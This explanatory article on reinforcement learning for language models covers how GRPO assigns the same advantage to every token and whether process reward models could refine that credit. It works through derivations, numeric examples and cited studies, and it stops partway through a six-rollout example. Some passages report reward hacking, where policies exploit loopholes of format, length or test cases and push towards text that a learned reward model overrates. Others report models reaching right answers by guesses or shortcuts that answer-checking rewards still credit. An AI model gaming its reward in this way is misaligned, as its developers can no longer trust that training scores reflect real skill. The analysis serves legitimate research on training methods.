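# Credit assignment in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and whether process reward models can refine it

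## What are GRPO and process reward models?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. Developers use it mostly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model answers the same problem several times, and training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It raised the model's accuracy on the competition benchmark MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI, 2025), and many other developers then adopted it.

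A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores each step of a solution. GRPO in its usual form instead gives every word of a solution the same number, which usually depends only on whether the final answer was right. Since the first GRPO paper, researchers have been asking whether step scores can improve on that single number.

### Training by policy gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including any reasoning, and a prefix is the part of a rollout written so far.

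The aim is a policy whose rollouts earn a high reward on average. Nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are far too many possible rollouts to add up. A piece of calculus gets round this: the gradient of a probability equals the probability multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), who build up the whole family of methods from this point in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, arrive at the policy gradient:

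$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $x$ the problem, $y$ a rollout with reward $R(y)$, $y_t$ its token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the prefix before it. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The right-hand side is an average over rollouts that the policy produces, so a modest sample is enough to estimate it.

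The training program samples a rollout and obtains its reward. For each token, it computes which small parameter change would raise the token's log-probability, then moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the reward. If the reward is negative, the parameters move the other way and the token becomes less likely.

Multiplying by the raw reward makes training updates noisy. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the policy usually earns 0.8 on some problem. A rollout that earns 0.7 is worse than usual, but the formula still pushes the probabilities of its tokens up, only slightly less than it does for a better rollout. Over a very large sample this corrects itself, because probabilities must sum to one, so the tokens pushed up most gain probability at the expense of the rest. Over a few rollouts it often does not. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of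 the expected reward, and multiply by the difference. This difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly and in which direction training changes a token's probability.

Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, and a good baseline makes the updates less noisy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proves that the average is unchanged. For a fixed prefix, the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to zero. The baseline multiplies this sum, so it contributes nothing on average. The proof requires only that the baseline does not depend on the token whose advantage it helps to set.

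### The critic in PPO

When the only reward comes at the end of a rollout, the same $R(y)$ multiplies every token's gradient term, so only the baseline can make the weight differ between positions. An obvious choice of baseline is the value of the current prefix, which is the average reward the policy earns when it continues from there. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this value is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer from that prefix.

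Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to predict the value of each prefix. If the critic puts the chance of success at 0.3 before a line of working and 0.6 after it, that line has an advantage of about +0.3, however the rollout ends. Implementations usually blend this step-by-step difference with the final reward, using a setting called $\lambda$. The advantage is the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next when $\lambda=0$, and the final reward minus the prediction at that token when $\lambda=1$.

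So PPO can give each token its own advantage if the critic is good enough, but training a good critic is demanding for language models. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, which adds heavily to the memory and computation, and it has to learn a prediction for every position from a reward that appears only at the last one. DeepSeek-AI add that in long reasoning the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at first, so the opening of an answer is a poor guide to how it will end. In the company's own comparison on MATH, with a model of 16 billion parameters, PPO at the customary $\lambda$ of 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO. After careful tuning, PPO did best at $\lambda=1$, the setting that relies least on the critic's predictions, and almost matched GRPO. This result covers only one critic on one task, but it helps explain why dropping the critic looked attractive.

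### The GRPO objective

GRPO takes its baseline from the rollouts themselves. For each problem the program samples $G$ rollouts, which form a group, and obtains a reward $r_i$ for each of them. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Every token of the rollout receives this same $A_i$. The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, which strictly breaks the condition in the proof above. The harm is nil: Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that averaging over only the other rollouts would give the same difference up to a constant factor, $(G-1)/G$, which amounts to a slightly different learning rate.

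With the advantages in hand, the program works out one term for each token $t$ of each rollout $i$:

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

It then adjusts the parameters to increase

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}\Big]$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$.

Apart from the advantage, nearly all of this comes from PPO.

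The **probability ratio** $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so a program may make several updates from one batch of rollouts. After the first update, the policy differs slightly from the one that generated the batch, and the ratio corrects for this difference. The ratio starts at 1, where increasing $\rho_{i,t}A_i$ is the same as following the policy gradient with $A_i$ as the multiplier.

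**Clipping** limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the value Schulman and colleagues suggest, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was before. A token with a negative advantage brings none once it has fallen to 0.8 times. The formula uses the lower of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a token that has moved in the wrong direction still receives the full gradient to correct it. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

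The **KL penalty**, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, holds the policy near a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. The initials stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Shao and colleagues estimate it token by token as

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

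which is zero where the two models agree and about 0.19 for a token that the policy has made twice as likely as the reference model does. They set $\beta$ to 0.04; for R1, DeepSeek-AI used 0.001. The penalty made most sense when a learned model supplied the reward, because such a model is trustworthy only on text resembling what it saw in training. Where a fixed rule supplies the reward this worry largely goes away, and Liu and colleagues leave the penalty out.

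The two fractions in front are averages, first over the tokens of a rollout and then over the group.

### Eight rollouts, two correct

Suppose we ask the policy how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3, but 16 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. The policy writes eight rollouts, two of which end in 67, and a rule gives each rollout a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

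The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(mean × (1 − mean)), which is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each of the two correct rollouts therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. They also don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages.

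Other splits of the same eight rollouts give other numbers:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | none |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both get advantages of large magnitude. In the first and last rows, the eight rollouts are either all wrong or all right, so each reward equals the mean and the formula gives 0/0. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or skip the group. Either way, the advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about correctness from the problem.

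Groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect are common. A policy that solves a problem with probability $p$ produces such a group with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the group size. If it solves a problem one time in twenty, about two-thirds of groups of eight will be unanimous. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would carry no signal. They also prove that, without clipping or the KL penalty, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is exactly the factor that scales the problem's update, so an evenly split group produces the largest update.

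### What later variants changed

Two revisions of GRPO from March 2025 appear often in later work. Liu and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by rollout length and by the standard deviation. The first had penalised long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and the second had given extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. With both removed, the advantages in the example above become +0.75 and −0.25. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation but averages over all the tokens in a group at once, so that a token has the same weight in a long rollout as in a short one. It also replaces groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward with new groups.

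*DAPO* also raises the upper clipping limit, drops the KL penalty and softens the penalty for answers that run too long. With all its changes combined, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 30% with plain GRPO. Both variants still compute one advantage per rollout and apply it to every token, so none of the improvement came from assigning credit within a rollout.

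### Outcome rewards and step scores

An outcome reward is a single reward for a whole rollout. It can come from a learned model, as in the original GRPO experiments, where Shao and colleagues trained a reward model to score answers. It can also come from a rule, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. For R1's mathematics problems, the rule compared the final answer, written in a set format, with the known answer; for programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. An early version called R1-Zero, trained with such rules and an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. A single outcome reward is therefore a strong baseline for more refined methods, even though it is crude.

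A PRM scores a rollout step by step, where a step is any stretch of text the designers choose to score as one unit, such as a line of working or a call to an outside tool. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes PRMs from outcome reward models and critics by what each measures. An outcome reward model is trained to predict whether the answer ends up right, a PRM scores whether the reasoning steps are sound, and a critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current point. The critic learns from the current policy's own rollouts and has to change as the policy changes, whereas a PRM learns from labels on individual steps, typically before the policy's training starts.

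One of the six wrong rollouts in the example might consist of three lines. The PRM scores here are invented, on a scale from 0 (unsound) to 1 (sound):

| Line | Advantage under GRPO | Possible PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| There are 50 multiples of 2 up to 100. | −0.58 | 0.98 |
| There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100. | −0.58 | 0.97 |
| So 50 + 33 = 83 numbers qualify. | −0.58 | 0.04 |

The verifiable reward for the whole solution is 0 because its answer is 83, not 67. GRPO penalises all three lines equally, although the first two are correct and any good solution could begin with them. The PRM's scores locate the error in the third line, which fails to subtract the 16 shared multiples. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each token or step contributed to the final result, and the step scores clearly do this better on this rollout.

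PRMs do less well in the opposite case, where a correct rollout contains a useless step. Suppose one of the two correct rollouts includes the irrelevant remark that 100 is a perfect square. GRPO gives the remark +1.73, the same as the rest of the rollout. A PRM that checks only whether each line is sound would also pass it, since the remark is true. Whether step scores help therefore depends partly on what they measure.

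The usefulness of process reward models also depends on how well they resist reward hacking during training. Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at the task it is meant to measure. Every source of reward is vulnerable, and Shen and colleagues note that policies exploit loopholes of format, length or test cases even in fixed rules. They consider learned reward models the most vulnerable, because such a model approximates the intended standard from limited data, and training pushes the policy towards unfamiliar text that the reward model overrates. DeepSeek-AI chose not to use learned outcome or process reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, citing the reward hacking it had observed in large-scale training and the expense of retraining the models.

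Yet *DeepSeekMath*, from the same company a year earlier, had already described a version of GRPO that uses step scores. These could help in the three-line rollout above, where all three lines get the same low score although only the third is wrong. But that score came from a rule that is hard to exploit. Step scores would come from a model that makes mistakes, and training would reward the policy for exploiting them. Can step scores still improve on a single score for the whole rollout?

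## What is lost when every token gets the same advantage?

GRPO gave all three lines of that wrong rollout the same −0.58 because the only reward comes at the end and the program subtracts the same baseline from it at every token. In reinforcement learning, the return at a token is the total reward still to come. Many applications discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay, but people who train reasoning models generally count rewards in full, so a single final reward gives every token of a rollout the same return.

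A critic's baseline, as in PPO, would still vary by prefix. An accurate critic might put the chance of success at 0.3 after the two correct lines and near 0 after "50 + 33 = 83", and that drop would locate the error. The group's mean reward estimates the value of only one prefix, the problem statement alone.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state the consequence as a theorem. For an outcome reward without discounting, the advantage at token $t$ of rollout $i$ is

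$$A_i(t)=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j\qquad\text{for every }t$$

In the proof, the return at every token is $r_i$ and the program computes the group mean once, so neither depends on $t$. The theorem leaves out the standard deviation, but that is also a single number for the whole group, so dividing by it doesn't introduce a dependence on $t$.

Because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, the rollout's contribution to an update is that advantage multiplied by a single direction, the parameter change that would make the entire rollout more likely. The advantage measures how the rollout compares with others in its group, but it doesn't identify which parts of the rollout were better or worse.

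### Right on average, but noisy

Over many rollouts, training generally won't teach the policy to avoid the two correct lines. Uniform credit produces a lot of variance, which is scatter that averages out, but in its basic form it produces no bias, which is error that remains however much data one collects.

Suppose at some point in a problem the policy picks move A or move B with equal probability. After A it reaches the right answer 40% of the time, and after B only 10%. Its overall success rate is 25%, so we can use the baseline of 0.25 and standard deviation of 0.433 from the group of eight with two correct answers.

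A token of move A then receives +1.73 with probability 0.4 and −0.58 with probability 0.6, so its mean advantage is 0.4 × 1.73 − 0.6 × 0.58 = +0.35. The mean for B is −0.35, so training correctly favours A in the long run. But 60% of the rollouts that contain A fail, and each failure pushes A's probability down.

The advantage of A has a standard deviation of 1.13, more than three times its mean. Averaging over $n$ visits reduces this to $1.13/\sqrt{n}$, so the mean exceeds one standard error after about eleven visits and two after about 43. Visits to B also help, since making B less likely makes A more likely. If we count both moves, seven or eight rollouts are enough for one standard error.

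A scorer that knew the exact chance of success after each move would give A (0.40 − 0.25)/0.433 = +0.35 every time, however the rollout ended. The difference is easiest to see before the division by 0.433:

| Rollout containing A | Reward minus baseline | Part due to A | Part due to everything after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds (40%) | +0.75 | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| Fails (60%) | −0.25 | +0.15 | −0.40 |

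GRPO gives every token of A the full value in the second column. The values in the last column average to zero, so they cancel out over many rollouts, but they obscure the 0.15 in individual ones. The choice between A and B accounts for only 12% of the variance in the reward. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) writes the same split for a rollout of any length. Each token's update contains its own contribution plus the contributions of all the other tokens, which act as noise.

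Giving every token the same advantage leaves the expected update the same as it would be with an exact advantage for each step. After a given token, the final reward is one random draw whose average is the value of the new prefix, so using the draw in place of that average does not change the expected update. Subtracting the value of the problem instead of the value of the current prefix does not change it either, because both are baselines that do not depend on which token comes next.

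This also applies to useless tokens, such as the remark that 100 is a perfect square. If the remark has no effect on the answer, anything else the policy might have written there would have received the same advantage on average. Pushing up all the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities leaves those probabilities unchanged. But Li and colleagues point out that the remark adds variance to the updates, because each time it appears it receives an advantage that depends on other tokens.

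Researchers sometimes conflate bias and variance. Mishra and colleagues describe a growing "bias" when GRPO handles a task with several turns and a reward at each, because the total still includes rewards from earlier turns. Including them does make the advantage an inaccurate estimate of how good the current turn was. But Shen and colleagues prove that rewards already settled when the policy writes a token contribute nothing to the average update, so they only make it noisier.

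An imperfect step scorer has the opposite weakness. If it wrongly estimated the chance of success as 20% after A and 30% after B, it would give A an advantage of −0.12 on every visit, and more rollouts would not correct the mistake.

### Longer rollouts, more noise

A rollout's update is a sum with one term per token, so longer rollouts have noisier updates. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) estimate that the variance grows roughly in proportion to length, assuming that each token adds about the same variance and that the terms are uncorrelated. To check this, they sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question from the model Qwen2.5-7B and measured how far each answer's gradient lay from the average. In the part of the last layer that they examined, the squared distance rose in proportion to the answer's length.

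When every token gets the same advantage, how much precision is lost as rollouts grow longer depends on how many of the extra tokens matter. If a rollout becomes ten times as long but contains no more decisive choices, the useful signal is unchanged and the variance is ten times as large, so the same precision takes about ten times as many rollouts. With exact step scores, tokens that don't affect the chance of success would have an advantage of zero and add no noise.

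GRPO's division by rollout length dampens the noise from long answers. He and colleagues calculate that, for an update of a given average size, GRPO is never noisier than *DAPO* or Dr. GRPO. They also show that the division introduces some bias by shrinking updates as answers lengthen during training, which slows learning. Their calculation assumes that length is unrelated to correctness. If wrong answers tend to run longer, the division also changes the direction of the average update, as Liu and colleagues objected. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to think this effect is small in GRPO: within one update, the contributions from right and wrong answers roughly balance.

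### Other departures from the average

The other parts of GRPO's formula need qualifications too, but most of these concern how problems are weighted against each other. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts, but with rewards of 0 and 1 it doesn't change the direction of a problem's average update. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO in effect maximises an arcsine transformation of the success rate rather than the success rate itself, though for a single problem the two rise together.

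*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the policy's success rate on a problem, but becomes biased once unanimous groups are dropped. For example, if the policy solves a problem one time in twenty and each group has eight answers, the mean reward in the remaining groups averages about 0.15 instead of 0.05. As a result, correct answers to hard problems get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy problems get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias.

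Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learns too little from hard problems, and they propose a correction. Leaving out unanimous groups has a much smaller effect on credit within a rollout. These groups would have contributed a zero update anyway, so omitting them changes the size of a problem's average update but not its direction.

Clipping affects individual tokens once the first update from a batch has moved their probability ratios away from 1. As Shen and colleagues describe, GRPO then corrects each token separately, although an exact correction for a whole-rollout reward would need the whole rollout's ratio. The upper clipping limit also restricts rare tokens most. At the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can gain up to ten percentage points from a batch before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 points.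 A good step that begins with an unlikely word therefore becomes more likely only slowly, even when its advantage is positive.

### Right answers by guesswork

A rule that checks only the final answer also rewards answers the policy reached by luck. In the counting problem, a rollout could find that 13 of the numbers up to 20 are divisible by 2 or 3, scale this up to get 65, and then settle on 67 for no good reason. Every token would get an advantage of +1.73, as in a sound derivation.

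More rollouts would not fix this. Suppose that move A in the earlier example is to guess from a pattern, and move B is to attempt a proper derivation. The guess succeeds 40% of the time and the derivation 10%, so training favours the guess. Using exact estimates of the chance of success would reinforce guessing even faster, since the guess would receive an advantage of +0.35 every time. To discourage guessing, a step scorer would have to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

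In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reach correct answers by shortcuts, which replace the reasoning a problem was meant to test with a search, an enumeration or a guess. They collected 3,528 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from eleven models. A panel of three models judged the solutions, using instructions the researchers had tuned on expert-labelled examples.

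The panel found shortcuts in 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest and GPT-4.1 the highest. Among all solutions, right or wrong, shortcuts were much more common on harder problems, appearing in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified. But the panel also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts had passed, so the figures could be too high where shortcuts are rare. The study's definition of a shortcut also covers more than guesswork. In one case, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested numbers nearby and found the primes. The study counts this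 as a shortcut, but many trainers would be happy to reward it, since a number has only one prime factorisation and the answer is therefore certain.

A second experiment suggests that much of the credit was nonetheless undeserved. Ren and colleagues told three of the models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to give up. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy had therefore come from answers that used shortcuts.

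All of these tests used finished models, so they can't show how much reward the shortcuts earn during GRPO training, or whether training makes them more common. Comparing model versions gives no clear sign that it does. Shortcuts became rarer across successive GPT and Gemini models, and in Claude Opus they declined from version 4.5 to 4.7 before rising in 4.8. Still, the study graded answers much as a verifiable reward does, so training on these problems with such a reward would have given full credit to every shortcut that ended in the right answer.

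### When more rollouts are enough

More data can at least reduce the noise that comes from giving every token the same advantage. Large groups and many small updates average it out, and R1-Zero's results show that this can work very well. How much the extra rollouts help depends partly on what they are used for.

Enlarging the groups soon stops helping. A bigger group gives a better estimate of the problem's value, but error in that estimate is not the main source of noise. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a group baseline multiplies the variance of the advantage by $1+1/G$ compared with an ideal baseline, an increase of only one eighth for groups of eight. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as groups grow, GRPO comes to match an algorithm that knows the problem's true value. They also show that, under an assumption that often holds roughly, no baseline that depends only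 on the problem does better. Their comparison excludes baselines that change with the prefix, such as a critic's.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, work out what a larger group can and cannot do. For an update that uses $B$ problems with $G$ rollouts each, the expected squared error of the gradient is

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the ideal update varies between problems, $c_2$ how much rollouts for the same problem vary even with a perfect baseline, and $c_3$ the extra noise from estimating the baseline within the group. Uniform credit adds noise mainly through $c_2$. The $c_2$ term depends only on the total number of rollouts, $BG$, so changing the group size with that total fixed does not affect it.

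Gong and colleagues' estimates of these quantities imply that the best group size is about 18 for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and about 24 for the harder problems used to train *DAPO*. At those sizes, the $c_2$ term makes up roughly nine-tenths of the error. The estimates come from one point partway through training and cover only the last four of each model's 28 layers, but the $c_2$ term exceeds the rest of the error by a wide margin. Once groups are a reasonable size, further improvement has to come from more rollouts in total or from less noisy credit.

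Generating rollouts takes most of the compute used in training, and halving the typical error requires four times as many. If a rollout ten times as long also needs ten times as many samples, the policy has to generate about a hundred times as many tokens for the same precision. Averaging is therefore practical when answers are short, a program can check them quickly and the policy succeeds reasonably often. It becomes difficult when a rollout runs to tens of thousands of tokens or waits on outside tools, and when successes are rare.

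Averaging also requires the same choice to recur often. In a group of eight, about four rollouts would contain move A. In a group of 64, the size Shao and colleagues used, about 32 would, which is enough for its mean advantage to stand out by 1.7 standard errors. But these counts assume that every rollout reaches the same choice. Real rollouts soon diverge, so except where rollouts in a group begin alike, most of the averaging has to come from similar moves in different problems.

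## Does GRPO already credit steps through shared beginnings?

Some of this averaging happens within a group when several rollouts open with the same words. In the counting problem, the wrong rollout that ends in 83 opens with the correct line "There are 50 multiples of 2 up to 100", which receives −0.58. Suppose three other rollouts, including both correct ones, open with the same line. Each token in the line then gets two contributions of +1.73 and two of −0.58, which average +0.58. Training therefore makes the line more likely, even though half of the rollouts that contain it failed.

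Sullivan and Koller formalise this observation in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). They prove that GRPO with outcome rewards has the same objective as an algorithm that scores individual steps, where each step's score is the average reward of the rollouts that share it. In an earlier version of the paper, Sullivan (2025) concludes that the result calls into question the benefit of adding a costly PRM to GRPO.

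### The tree and the theorem

The proof arranges a group of rollouts as a tree. All the rollouts start at the root, and the tree branches wherever rollouts that have been identical so far differ in their next token, until each rollout has its own branch. A step is the text between one branching point and the next, so the steps depend entirely on where the sampled rollouts diverge.

Let $S$ be the set of rollouts that share a step, and $|S|$ their number. The step's score and advantage are

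$$\hat R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}r_i,\qquad \hat A(S)=\frac{\hat R(S)-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The score is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value, meaning that it is calculated from the results of sampled continuations. Here the continuations are the rest of each rollout in $S$. The theorem is that GRPO's objective for the group stays exactly the same if every token receives its step's advantage, $\hat A(S)$, instead of its rollout's advantage, $A_i$.

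The key to the proof is that rollouts in $S$ are identical up to and including any token $t$ of the shared step. The policy therefore gives that token the same probability in each of them, and the probability ratio $\rho_t$ and KL term $D_t$ are the same too. Only the advantages differ, and they add up:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\big(\rho_tA_i-\beta D_t\big)=|S|\,\big(\rho_t\hat A(S)-\beta D_t\big)$$

This holds because the average of $A_i$ over the set is $\hat A(S)$. Every token of every rollout belongs to exactly one step, so repeating the calculation for all steps gives the whole objective.

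The theorem makes two assumptions about training. The first is that the program averages over all the tokens in a group at once, as *DAPO* does and as common training software does by default. The original GRPO instead divides by each rollout's length, so a shared opening counts for more in a short rollout than in a long one. *DaGRPO* (2025) gives the update for a token shared by rollouts $j$ and $k$ as proportional to $A_j/n_j+A_k/n_k$. If a correct rollout of 100 tokens has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one of 300 tokens has −1, the total is 1/100 − 1/300, which is positive, so training would reinforce the opening only because the correct rollout was shorter.

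The second assumption is that training makes one update per batch, so the probability ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect. With further updates, a shared token's ratio may rise above the upper clipping limit. Clipping then removes the gradient from successful rollouts but keeps the gradient from failed ones, so the two no longer combine into the step's average.

### The same update in another form

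The theorem rearranges a sum without changing the gradient or adding information about which steps were good. Our count of the visits needed to distinguish move A's benefit from noise already included GRPO's averaging over shared prefixes, so the tree doesn't reduce that number.

It is also compatible with Mishra and colleagues' proof that GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. Their result describes one rollout's contribution to the update, whereas the tree describes the total from all the rollouts. Yet the two papers draw nearly opposite practical conclusions from the same update. Mishra and colleagues consider GRPO poorly suited to learning which step of an argument matters and call PRMs a natural remedy.

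Much of the disagreement comes from the word "model". Sullivan defines a PRM as any function that divides a rollout into steps and assigns each a reward, so an outcome reward counts as a PRM with a single step. The PRM built into GRPO has no parameters of its own and cannot score a rollout without others to compare it with. It also doesn't check whether the reasoning is sound, so a lucky guess can still score highly.

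An opening shared by the whole group gets an advantage of zero, because the average reward of the rollouts that share it is the group's average. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) illustrates this with two rollouts on a word problem. Both begin by letting x be the number of apples, but one then computes 5 · 3 = 15 and the other 5 + 3 = 8. Their opposite updates cancel on the shared opening, so the reward affects only the steps after the rollouts diverge. According to the paper, the updates in larger groups should leave a small remainder, partly because the numbers of right and wrong answers can differ. But advantages in a group sum to zero whatever those numbers are, so under the theorem's assumptions the reward has no effect on an opening the whole group shares.

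*DaGRPO* treats this kind of cancellation as a defect, arguing that the policy fails to learn valid patterns of reasoning, or even "unlearns" them, because they also appear in wrong answers. But a zero update doesn't make a pattern less likely, and an exact step scorer would often give nearly the same result. If the policy almost always begins a problem in one way, its chance of success is almost the same before and after that opening, so the opening deserves almost no credit or blame.

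### How much do rollouts share?

If all the rollouts in a group diverged at the same token, the tree would be flat and the step scores would add nothing to the outcome rewards. To measure how often this happens, Sullivan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, on the OpenRS reasoning problems. Only 12 of 6,700 trees were flat with groups of six rollouts, and none of 1,100 were with groups of 36.

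These counts set a very low bar for calling a tree non-flat. A tree of six rollouts is flat only if all six have different tokens at the first point where any of them differ. A language model usually has only a few likely tokens at any position, so two of the six will almost always have the same one. The tree then counts as non-flat even if those two differ at the next token. A flat tree of 36 rollouts would need 36 different tokens at that first point.

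A better measure is the proportion of each rollout that it shares with at least one other rollout. Sullivan plots this proportion over training but gives no figure, and reports that it rises drastically as accuracy on held-out problems levels off. The number of branching points along a rollout also rises. Sullivan links both trends to the finding in *DAPO* that a policy's choices become much less varied during GRPO training. Shared beginnings are therefore most extensive late in training, when the policy is exploring least.

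Long shared beginnings also consist mostly of tokens to which the policy gave a probability close to 1. If two identical beginnings have a 90% chance of matching at each next token, they have a 12% chance of matching for 20 more tokens, but only about one chance in 38,000 of matching for 100. Rollouts in Sullivan's experiment could run to 4,096 tokens, and two of them could share hundreds only if they matched at almost every token. Training has little effect on a token whose probability is already close to 1, so credit is more useful at the branching points, where more than one token was reasonably likely.

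This credit is most useful when rollouts diverge at the step that decides whether the answer is right. In the counting problem, two rollouts might share both correct lines, after which one subtracts the 16 shared multiples and the other concludes 83. GRPO would credit the first choice and penalise the second, much as a good PRM would. But if rollouts diverge over a choice of words in the first sentence and the mistake comes 2,000 tokens later, every token in a rollout after that first difference again gets the same advantage. Methods that deliberately create extra branches try to avoid this.

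The tree misses some of the overlap between rollouts. "There are 50 multiples of 2" and "We have 50 multiples of 2" belong to separate branches from the first word, although the updates for both affect many of the same parameters. Mishra and colleagues found signs of such overlap when they trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K. They recorded each rollout's contribution to the gradient in selected layers, and the contributions effectively covered only about two independent directions, even in groups of eight rollouts. They suspect that this is partly because answers to the same problem have a similar structure. Such overlap lets training average over similar steps, but it doesn't locate the mistake within any one rollout.

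### Six rollouts and a proposed correction

Sullivan also uses the tree to argue that GRPO has a flaw. In the paper's example, six rollouts receive rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5. Rollouts 1 and 2 share an opening. Rollouts 3, 4 and 5 share their first four tokens, and rollouts 4 and 5 also share the next two. Rollout 6 has no opening in common with the others.

The group's mean reward is 0.42 and its standard deviation is 0.38. This is the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ and so comes out slightly larger than the version used for the groups of eight. The advantages are:

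| Step | Mean reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening of rollouts 1 and 2 | 0.50 | +0.22 |
| Shared opening of rollouts 3, 4 and 5 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| Next two tokens of rollouts 4 and 5 | 0 | −1.11 |
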